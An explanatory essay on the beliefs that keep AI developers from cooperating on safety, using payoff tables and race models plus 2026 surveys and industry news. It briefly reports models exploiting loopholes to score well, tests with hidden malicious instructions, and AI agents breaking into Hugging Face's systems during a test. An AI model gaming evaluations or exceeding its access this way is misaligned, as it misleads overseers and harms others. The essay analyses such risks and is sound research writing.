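# Beliefs that keep AI developers from cooperating on safety across borders

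## What are the three beliefs, and what would cooperation be?

Companies that train advanced AI models have to divide their money, staff and time between making the models more capable and making them safe. Safety work is anything that lowers the risk of a model harming people, such as testing it for dangerous abilities, guarding it against misuse, and withholding it if the tests go badly. Much of this work slows a company down, so even a company that wants to do it may cut it short if it expects its rivals to do the same. If they all do this, every company ends up with riskier products than it wanted.

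Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) while all three worked at OpenAI, an American AI company. The paper proposes practical steps to make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is to correct three mistaken beliefs: that the risks of AI can be ignored, that a rival's gain matters more than one's own, and that competitors' interests conflict more than they do.

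The leading US developers at the end of 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all released new flagship models in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Their main Chinese challengers include Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Tencent, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Europe's top developer is Mistral. It came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded the companies on safety.

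### What cooperation means

Developers cooperate on safety when each keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, on the understanding that the others do the same. A developer defects when it lets its investment fall below that level. Askell and colleagues consider a level acceptable if most people would tolerate the risks, given how severe the harm could be, and if the evidence behind the risk estimates is good enough.

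In practice, cooperation might look like this:

- A developer tests a new model before release, for example by letting outside specialists try to make it help with a cyberattack, and its rivals do the same with theirs.
- A developer delays a release that it cannot yet show to be safe. In 2019 OpenAI put out its language model GPT-2 in stages because of safety and security concerns, and gave a few research partners access so that they could study it.
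- Developers tell each other and the public about dangers they have found. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four other companies jointly urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports.

None of this requires developers to stop competing. They can still compete over customers, prices, researchers and technical leads, as long as they do not skimp on safety to do it.

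The line between cooperating and defecting is not sharp. Developers can invest more or less in safety, and one may find it hard to tell whether a rival is keeping its side of an agreement. A company can also defect unintentionally because it did not foresee the effects of a small safety budget. Askell and colleagues treat the choice as binary to simplify their analysis, and they list this as one of its shortcomings.

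In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The heads of several other American AI firms soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). Pacing restricts competition because developers would hold back the capabilities they compete on. Cooperation in the 2019 sense requires less, although a developer that delays an unsafe release is already pacing a little.

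### Why safety may get too little money

In most industries, companies have reasons to sell safe products. Customers pay less for dangerous ones, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (OpenAI, 2019), a plain-language summary of the paper, gives the example of a car without working brakes, which nobody would pay much for. Askell and colleagues think AI companies have these same reasons, but that the reasons are weaker.

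A bank or hospital that pays for access to an AI model has no good way to tell how safe it is, since even specialists struggle to explain why a neural network, the type of program behind these models, gives the answers it does. Most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The tracker, from a startup called Gray Swan, tested whether models exploit loopholes to score well without really doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Yet another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best in tests with malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads, so the maker's name is a poor guide to safety. Buyers will not pay for differences they cannot see. They could wait to see which products fail, but that is a bad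 plan if a failure might be irreversible.

Developers may not know how safe their models are either. A developer that overestimates its models' safety will invest too little in improving it, even if it has every reason to care.

Much of the harm also falls on people who neither made nor bought the system. If a court uses a biased program to predict who will reoffend, the accused suffer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people who suffer psychological and social harm when someone uses AI to make sexual images of them without their consent. Liability law can make the company pay for some of these harms. It works less well for diffuse harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, because no single company clearly caused them. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it little reason to guard against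 a catastrophe that would cost more than that.

The economist's version of this problem can arise even where no outsider is hurt. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Safer training would help all the agencies, but the developer recovers only part of that benefit through its fees, so it may invest too little. Because the agencies compete, they tend to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits, so competition can favour safety among firms that use a model. But the main analysis has only one developer and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it does not settle what happens when developers race each other.

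That leaves regulation, but good rules for AI remain hard to write because regulators need a detailed grasp of a technology that changes quickly and that its makers know far better. A company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another, so governments may compete to offer the lightest ones. There is more regulation aimed at AI now than in 2019, when Askell and colleagues wrote that there was little. The Future of Life Institute describes developers updating their safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approach, and reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026.

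### How competition makes it worse

Even a developer without rivals would face these weak incentives. Suppose that several companies are working on similar systems, and that coming first is worth more than coming second. If one company cuts its safety testing to move faster, its chances of winning improve and everyone else's get worse, which gives the others a reason to cut their testing too. Once they have all done so, each has roughly the same chance of winning as before, but a more dangerous product. In the extreme case, even the winner would barely benefit from winning.

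Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each believes that it gains by defecting. An older definition, which the philosopher Jon Elster drew from the economist Thomas Schelling, requires that each party gains by defecting whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each gains by defecting given what it expects the others to do. Those expectations can be wrong. A footnote adds that some collective action problems exist because someone is mistaken about what cooperating or defecting would bring, and that correcting the mistake can solve those problems.

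Real companies have shown signs of such pressure. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits, and some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. The retreat fits the theory but does not prove that competition caused it, because a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise for some other reason can also cite its rivals.

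A race to the bottom is not inevitable. Askell and colleagues assume that whoever comes first gains at least a moderate advantage, but they concede that latecomers do better in many markets because they can learn from the front-runner's research and mistakes. They also treat profit as companies' only motive, a worst case they do not find plausible. Drug companies also have strong reasons to hurry, yet they do not race to the bottom, most likely because regulation, liability and the market make unsafe products expensive for them.

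A large enough shared danger can also restrain rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how one careless developer could devastate the whole industry. Every developer then wants the others to be careful, but each is still tempted to spend less on its own precautions, since its competitors would bear most of the damage. Fudenberg and Koh model a similar situation in which two firms each choose how fast to advance. If capabilities run ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In their model, the firms race when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high, meaning that neither firm would gain by abandoning it alone. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

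### The three beliefs and the four strategies

The three beliefs appear together in one sentence of section 3.1 of the 2019 paper, as examples of misconceptions that stand in the way of cooperation. In the authors' words, they are:

- "incorrect beliefs that safety and security risks can be safely ignored". A developer who thinks this sees safety testing as a cost without a return.
- "an unwarranted focus on relative gains and losses instead of absolute gains and losses". A developer might turn down a shared testing standard that would benefit it, because a rival would benefit more.
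- "mistaken belief in interests being more misaligned than they are". A developer might assume that its rival would accept a serious accident as the price of winning, when the rival fears one just as much.

The second concerns what a developer pays attention to, so it is not strictly a belief, and the word "unwarranted" allows for cases where watching a rival's gains is sensible. The third is a matter of degree, since competitors' interests do conflict to some extent and the mistake is to overestimate how much.

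Correcting misconceptions belongs to the first of four strategies in the paper:

- Promote accurate beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation. Besides correcting mistakes, this means making shared concerns common knowledge, so that all developers know of them and know that the others know. The authors cite the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose many signatories committed themselves to avoiding an arms race. They also warn against needlessly hostile talk about AI development, which could bring about the hostility it describes.
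- Do research together, for example on test methods, on data sets for safety work or on defences against fake images and recordings, within the limits of antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which cites the 2019 paper, recommends the same remedy.
- Open more of AI development to outside scrutiny. A company can explain its release decisions, pay people who find flaws or let visitors into the laboratory. OpenAI has recently agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess a developer's work from within, as Mowshowitz reports. Full openness is not the aim, because some information is private or would help people misuse the systems.
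- Reward high safety standards and penalise low ones. The means range from praise and criticism to fines and early access to new computing hardware. The Future of Life Institute says that its grades are meant to create this sort of pressure, through companies' reputations.

The first strategy helps developers understand their current situation more accurately. The other three mostly change that situation by making safety cheaper, cheating easier to notice or good conduct more profitable, although research partners and outside inspectors can also change beliefs. Better information alone will not lead a developer to cooperate if it already understands its situation and still expects to gain by defecting.

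The paper is mainly about companies and touches on the international case only briefly. Most directly, it warns that developers may wrongly think they have no concerns in common, and that avoiding this misunderstanding may matter most across countries with different languages and "cultural frames of reference". It also mentions language and distance as barriers to joint research, and leaves the role of governments in problems between companies from different countries for later work. OpenAI's summary also defers cooperation between states.

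Askell and colleagues offer no evidence that developers hold any of the three beliefs. The works they cite for the first belief describe the risks of AI, not what companies think of them, and they cite nothing comparable for the other two. They also do not show that a company that gave up one of these beliefs would spend more on safety or delay a release. They advise correcting people who are "demonstrably uninformed", but it remains to be shown whether that describes the people who run AI companies in the United States and China.

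## How do beliefs decide whether a developer cooperates?

A mistaken belief hinders cooperation only if the developer would act differently without it. To work out what makes cooperation attractive, Askell and colleagues use a small model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### The payoff table

Two developers each decide whether to cooperate on safety or to defect. That gives four possible outcomes. Each has a payoff, which is what a developer expects the outcome to be worth once it has counted revenue, reputation, accidents and anything else it cares about. The 2019 paper gives each developer its own payoffs. If the two are alike, one set of four is enough:

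| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer cooperates | a | b |
| Developer defects | c | d |

A developer's payoff is *a* if both developers take care, *b* if it takes care while its rival cuts corners and perhaps reaches the market first, *c* if it cuts corners while its rival takes care, and *d* if both cut corners.

The developer does not know what its rival will do, so it has to weigh the two columns by how likely they are. Let p be the probability that the rival cooperates. Cooperating is then the better choice if

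p·a + (1−p)·b > p·c + (1−p)·d

The left side is the average payoff from cooperating and the right side is the average payoff from defecting. All five quantities are the developer's own estimates. Two companies in the same position can therefore choose differently, and a company can defect when it would have done better by cooperating.

Rearranging the condition gives the trust threshold, the probability of the rival's cooperation above which cooperating is the better choice:

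p > (d−b) / ((a−c) + (d−b))

Here a−c is what a developer gains by cooperating with a rival that cooperates, and d−b is what it loses by cooperating with a rival that defects. The formula applies only if both differences are positive. If c is larger than a and d is larger than b, defecting is better whatever the rival does, so trusting the rival more gives the developer no reason to cooperate.

### The five factors

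Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more attractive, one for each quantity:

- High trust raises p. A company can encourage it by letting visitors into its laboratory, so that rivals can see whether it keeps its word.
- Shared upside raises a. Customers may pay more for safe products, for example.
- Low exposure raises b. A careful developer has less to fear from a careless rival if customers will still pay extra for the safer product.
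- Low advantage lowers c. Fines and lawsuits have this effect because they make it less profitable to cut corners.
- Shared downside lowers d. The name sounds like bad news, but the worse a race looks to everyone in it, the more reason they have to avoid it.

One of the paper's footnotes swaps b and c, apparently by mistake, since the main text agrees with the table.

A single change often affects several factors. A fine for skimping on safety lowers both c and d. Close competition raises c, because a small saving on safety may be enough to overtake a rival that is slightly ahead. It also lowers p, since each company knows the other is tempted. Askell and colleagues note that this fits a 2016 race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which front-runners take more risks when a competitor is close behind.

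If one company shows that it trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return. A loss of trust can spread in the same way, so Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness, which can stop a misunderstanding from leading each company to trust the other less and less.

### How a belief about risk changes the game

The numbers in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary. Suppose first that accidents never happen, and that a=6, b=0, c=8 and d=3. A developer that cuts safety while its rival cooperates gets ahead and earns 8 instead of 6. If both cut safety, neither gets ahead and customers pay less for the unreliable products, so each earns 3.

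Now add accidents. Each developer that cuts safety costs both developers x, which is the likelihood of an accident multiplied by the damage. One careless developer lowers everyone's payoff by x, and two lower it by 2x:

| Accident cost x | a | b | c | d | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 3 | Defect |
| 1 | 6 | −1 | 7 | 1 | Defect |
| 2.5 | 6 | −2.5 | 5.5 | −2 | Cooperate if p is above 0.5 |
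| 4 | 6 | −4 | 4 | −5 | Cooperate |

At x=1 the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that defects gets 7 instead of 6 if its rival cooperates, and 1 instead of −1 if its rival defects, so it does better by defecting even if it is certain that its rival will cooperate. Both developers therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had cooperated.

At x=2.5 the developers face a stag hunt, a game named for two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. A developer that expects its rival to cooperate gets 6 by cooperating and 5.5 by defecting, so it cooperates. One that expects its rival to defect gets −2 by defecting and −2.5 by cooperating, so it defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, since neither developer gains by changing course alone, and which one occurs depends on whether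 the developers trust each other to cooperate.

At x=4, cooperating is better in both columns. A careless rival does a developer a lot of damage, but the developer would make things even worse by being careless too.

In this example, when the accident cost x is between 2 and 3, the trust threshold is 3−x. At x=2.1 a developer needs to be more than 90% sure that its rival will cooperate, and at x=2.9 only 10%. Outside that range, even a large change of belief may have no effect. For example, a developer that raises its estimate of the accident cost from zero to 1.5 will still defect.

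Developers decide based on what they believe an accident would cost, but their payoffs depend on the actual cost. Suppose that x is really 4 but both developers think it is 1. Each defects and expects a payoff of 1, but on average gets −5. If they had known the true cost, both would have cooperated and each would have got 6.

A single mistaken developer can be enough to cause this kind of failure. Suppose x is 2.5, and one developer knows this but the other thinks it is 1. The mistaken developer defects. If the better-informed one expects this, it defects too, because it prefers −2 to −2.5. Askell and colleagues describe the same effect, saying that when some companies underrate the risks, cautious companies trust them less and expect more harm if those companies get ahead.

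The five factors do not always help. Suppose that one careless developer lowers each company's payoff by 1, but two together lower it by 5, perhaps because their unsafe systems interact badly. The payoffs are then 6, −1, 7 and −2, and each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival, which game theorists call an anti-coordination game. A developer that trusts its rival to be careful now has a reason to be careless, and it does better by cooperating only if p is below 0.5. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this exception in their footnotes.

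### What other models add

Several researchers have modelled AI races between countries, and they also find that the kind of game depends on the risk. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that want artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated path. If the expected benefit of accelerating alone is larger than the harm from a catastrophe, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is larger, it is stable for both countries to choose the normal path, but also for both to accelerate.

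Their model has no stage like x=4, where taking care is the better choice whatever the rival does. They assume that a catastrophe does the same harm whether one country accelerates or both do, so holding back does not reduce the harm once a rival has accelerated. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about AI far more capable than people, similarly assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes 10%, or 1% if a disaster is 99 times as bad. The post's author adds in a comment that pausing could be the better choice whatever the rival does if the loser's system were dangerous too.

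A lot therefore depends on whether a developer's own care reduces the danger when its rival is careless. It usually does for ordinary accidents, because a company that tests its medical chatbot properly prevents harm from its own chatbot. The same care may help much less against a catastrophe that the rival could cause alone.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, or pause. A state that wins by racing runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a state that pauses makes a safe winner slightly more likely. The paper's formulas give three outcomes for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology. Both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.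 Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the outcome depends on trust. Above that, each state pauses whatever the other does.

They also find a case that cannot arise between identical developers. A state that is ahead may pause because it fears a catastrophe, while the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe. The paper's thresholds also depend on the assumed 15%, which is based on surveys of experts.

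Whether the risk of an AI race changes the game depends on which payoffs it lowers. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets a=3 if both countries cooperate, b=0 if it cooperates while the other races, c=4 if it races alone and d=2 if both race. They then argue that a race would be more dangerous than its supporters admit, and lower d to 1. Racing is still the better choice whatever the other country does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. To make the game a stag hunt, the risk would also have to bring the payoff for racing alone below 3. They also question that payoff, since a small lead in AI may not be enough to dominate everyone else.

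Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, respond more directly to supporters of a race. The United States might race if it assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if these assumptions are true, a race would also be extremely dangerous. They conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

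These models show what would follow from a given belief about risk, but not how large the risk is or what any company believes about it.

### What changes when developers meet again

AI companies release one model after another, and each company can respond to what its rivals did last time. Askell and colleagues think a payoff table that models only a single choice is more likely to overstate than understate how hard it is to cooperate.

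When x=1, as before, neither developer has a reason to cooperate in a single round. Suppose instead that the game repeats, and each developer cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Let w be the weight a developer puts on the next round relative to the current one. If w is 0.5, a payoff in the next round counts half as much as one now, and a payoff in the round after that counts a quarter as much.

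- A developer that always cooperates gets 6 in every round, which adds up to 6/(1−w).
- A developer that defects gets 7 now and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 7 + w/(1−w).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if w is at least (c−a)/(c−d), which is (7−6)/(7−1), or 1/6. The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is the difference between the payoffs from exploiting a rival and from mutual defection.

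Repetition also makes trust matter again. With w at 0.5, two developers that follow this rule get 12 each, and two that always defect get 2 each. If one follows the rule and the other always defects, the follower gets 0 and the defector gets 8. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt with a trust threshold of one third. Askell and colleagues likewise suggest that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may be more like a stag hunt. The developers can still both keep defecting if neither expects the other to follow the rule.

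Beliefs about risk still matter in the repeated game. A developer that thinks accidents do no harm gains 2 by defecting, and then loses only 3 (6 minus 3) in each later round. It will therefore cooperate only if its weight is at least 2/5, instead of 1/6.

The weight a developer gives later rounds depends on how patient it is and on whether it expects another round. A developer that expects one final winner gives later rounds little weight. If a company would normally give the next round a weight of 0.9, but thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will have won the race by then, the weight drops to 0.09 and the company defects.

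One reason to expect a final winner is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. A small lead might then quickly grow too large for any rival to close. In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered the case for a definite finish line speculative and thought AI companies might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. They warned that very rapid progress would make the competition more like a game with a single round, which weakens the reasons to cooperate.

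Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as an event that ends the game and could arrive in any round. Cooperation is easier in their model if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and if cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. They also point out that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma breaks down if everyone knows which round will be the last. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so promising to do so gives nobody a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that firms which care more about future profits are more likely to sustain pacing.

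A developer that looks only at the next release may not notice that it could gain from cooperating. In the race game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn only 1 each, so players who consider a single round have no reason to want mutual safety. But unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each before accounting for that risk. Mutual safety is therefore better for both once the risk exceeds about 13%.

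### What each mistaken belief distorts

A developer who believes that risks can be ignored sets x too low. It then overestimates c and d, so cutting corners looks better than it is. It also overestimates b, because it overlooks the damage that a careless rival could do to it. This makes cooperating look better too, but in the example defecting gains more. If the rival cooperates, setting x too low raises only the apparent payoff from defecting. If the rival defects, it raises the apparent payoff from defecting by twice as much as the apparent payoff from cooperating.

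An unwarranted focus on relative gains can distort all four payoffs, and Askell and colleagues connect it with every factor except trust. Mutual cooperation looks less attractive to a developer that resents its rival's share of the benefits, and falling behind a careless rival looks worse. Leaving a careful rival behind looks better, and even a damaging race may seem tolerable if the rival suffers as much. The size of the distortion depends on how much weight the developer gives its rival's payoff.

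Askell and colleagues expect a developer that overestimates how much interests conflict to misjudge b and c. It may think that a rival which got ahead would use its lead to shut everyone else out, and so fear cooperating alone more than it needs to. In the example with x=2.5, lowering b from −2.5 to −4 raises the trust threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. The developer may also overvalue getting ahead first, which raises c.

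The same belief can lower p, although Askell and colleagues do not list trust among the factors it affects. A developer that thinks its rival would accept a serious accident in order to win will expect that rival to defect. If both companies think this about each other, both may defect in a stag hunt even though each would have preferred to cooperate. Each will then see the other's defection as proof that it was right about its rival.

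### Limits of the model

The table leaves out three complications that Askell and colleagues acknowledge: developers can cooperate partially, they can defect unintentionally, and their conduct is hard to observe. If a developer keeps its tests for cyberattacks but shortens the rest, its rival has to judge how much safety work to expect, which a single probability of cooperation cannot describe.

A company that defects without meaning to never makes the comparison in the inequality. A larger reward for cooperating will not help much if the company thinks it is already cooperating.

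Hidden conduct is a particular problem in the repeated game, where the threat to stop cooperating deters a developer from defecting only if the other side would notice. Fudenberg and Koh examine a version of this problem in which firms can hide new capabilities until they release them. The longer the delay before release, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain pacing. Developers may also think they see a defection when there was none, and if they stop cooperating for good after a single defection, one such false alarm is enough to end an agreement that both were keeping.

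## Do developers think AI risks can be ignored?

A developer that cuts corners on safety may think that the risks can be ignored, but other attitudes lead to the same conduct:

- It may deny the risk. A company might be sure that its model is ordinary software and cannot do serious harm.
- It may think the risk is small, and decide that a few more weeks of testing would cost more than they are worth.
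- It may expect that someone else will solve the problem, or that there will be time to solve it later. A company might follow its government's rules and assume that the regulators have thought of everything.
- It may admit the risk and carry on as though it did not count. Its chief executive might warn journalists that AI could kill everyone, then release the next model on schedule.

Evidence of danger could change how a developer behaves if it denies the risk or thinks the risk is small. In the earlier payoff example, such a developer sets the accident cost x too low. A developer that is waiting for someone else to address the risk needs different information, such as whether any regulator is working on the problem. But a developer that already admits the risk will learn little from another warning. It may be cutting corners on safety because it expects its rivals to do so, or because outsiders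 would bear most of the harm.

These attitudes can all exist within one company. Its safety researchers may worry about AI risks while the managers who set their budget do not, so a survey of researchers is only indirect evidence of the beliefs behind a company's decisions.

### What AI researchers believe

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the main figures.

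The project emailed 19,874 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the project removed those it had invited by mistake. It asked respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

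These are guesses about an event without precedent. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, but the worried members of each group may still have replied more often. The most important limitation for judging what developers think is that the 2024 sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research.

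The respondents also expect powerful AI sooner than they used to. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that by 2061 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. By the end of 2024 their estimate was 2042. When asked about automating every occupation instead, they gave 2098, and AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Someone thinking of the later date can more easily put off work on safety.

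*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated, so people who think the risks are exaggerated do not necessarily want to ignore them.

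Only 17% of respondents said that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Those from industry disagreed most firmly, yet they were also the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. Fewer than 20 respondents came from industry, and they did not necessarily work for companies that train advanced models.

Many of the experts did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) thought people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those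 who knew the term well.

People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think AI risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with one accounting for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation also does not show that learning such terms makes anyone worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn them.

Field also tested whether information changes people's minds. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts: a summary of the dangers by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not mention extinction or AGI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.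 Still, the result suggests that a short text is unlikely to convince many sceptics.

A later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers more kinds of harm. In it, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. A catastrophe could be far less severe than extinction, for example more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers and to those who govern AI, such as regulators.

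More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

Good survey evidence on the staff of Chinese AI companies is lacking. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritise them differently, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. He knows both communities well, but his opinion can't replace a survey of the people who train the models.

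### What developers say

The heads of the leading American companies have admitted the risk for years. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, though people define catastrophe differently. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives 10–25%, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, gives 10–30%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun gives less than 0.01%.

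The danger became less hypothetical in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test at OpenAI. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the break-in, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

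Warnings from inside the industry became much blunter after that. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the company, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Altman said that progress "should be slower" and that competitive pressure does not justify recklessness, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Dario Amodei published his call for pacing the same month.

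The incident probably made such statements more urgent, but the belief behind them came earlier. Shortly before the incident, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers were heavily conditional. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together on the same verifiable terms, and no company promised to go first. OpenAI also released a powerful new model, Astra, in early September, so it is hard to tell how much the break-in itself changed the tone.

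Chinese developers talk less about extinction and more about what AI could soon do. In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published a five-stage plan for recursive self-improvement. In the last stage, an AI would keep improving the methods by which AI improves. The researchers want strict safeguards, including test environments that show an update is safe before anyone uses it, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. The same month, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising round on its next models and a "fully self-training system".

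The researchers name a danger and propose a way to handle it, so they do not seem to be denying the risk. They may believe that ordinary testing will be enough. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) shares his impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If he is right, they may think the risk is small because the worst scenarios involve systems they do not expect to build. But this is one observer's impression, and he adds that opinion can shift quickly.

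### The case for scepticism

Some experts think the warnings of extinction are unfounded, so in their view a developer that gives them little weight is not making a mistake. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that a scientific claim must be disprovable by evidence. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* compares the warnings with Elon Musk's plan to send people to Mars. Anyone can check whether Musk has a working vehicle or a lander, but a prediction that AI will kill everyone within ten years comes with few details that can be checked.

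Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that AI could wipe out humanity with an engineered virus. Making one requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and a single mistake can ruin it. If it were easy, he says, designing drugs would be easy too.

Together, these objections make a serious case. Nobody has shown how a system would get from hacking a computer to killing eight billion people, and the steps outside the computer may be the hardest. A 10% estimate does not come from counting past events, so it is less precise than it sounds.

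Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replies that an AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. People already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction, thinks an AI might use an automated laboratory instead. Larsen and Soares explain how an AI could get laboratory work done without a body, but they don't show that the biology would work, which was Xing's main point.

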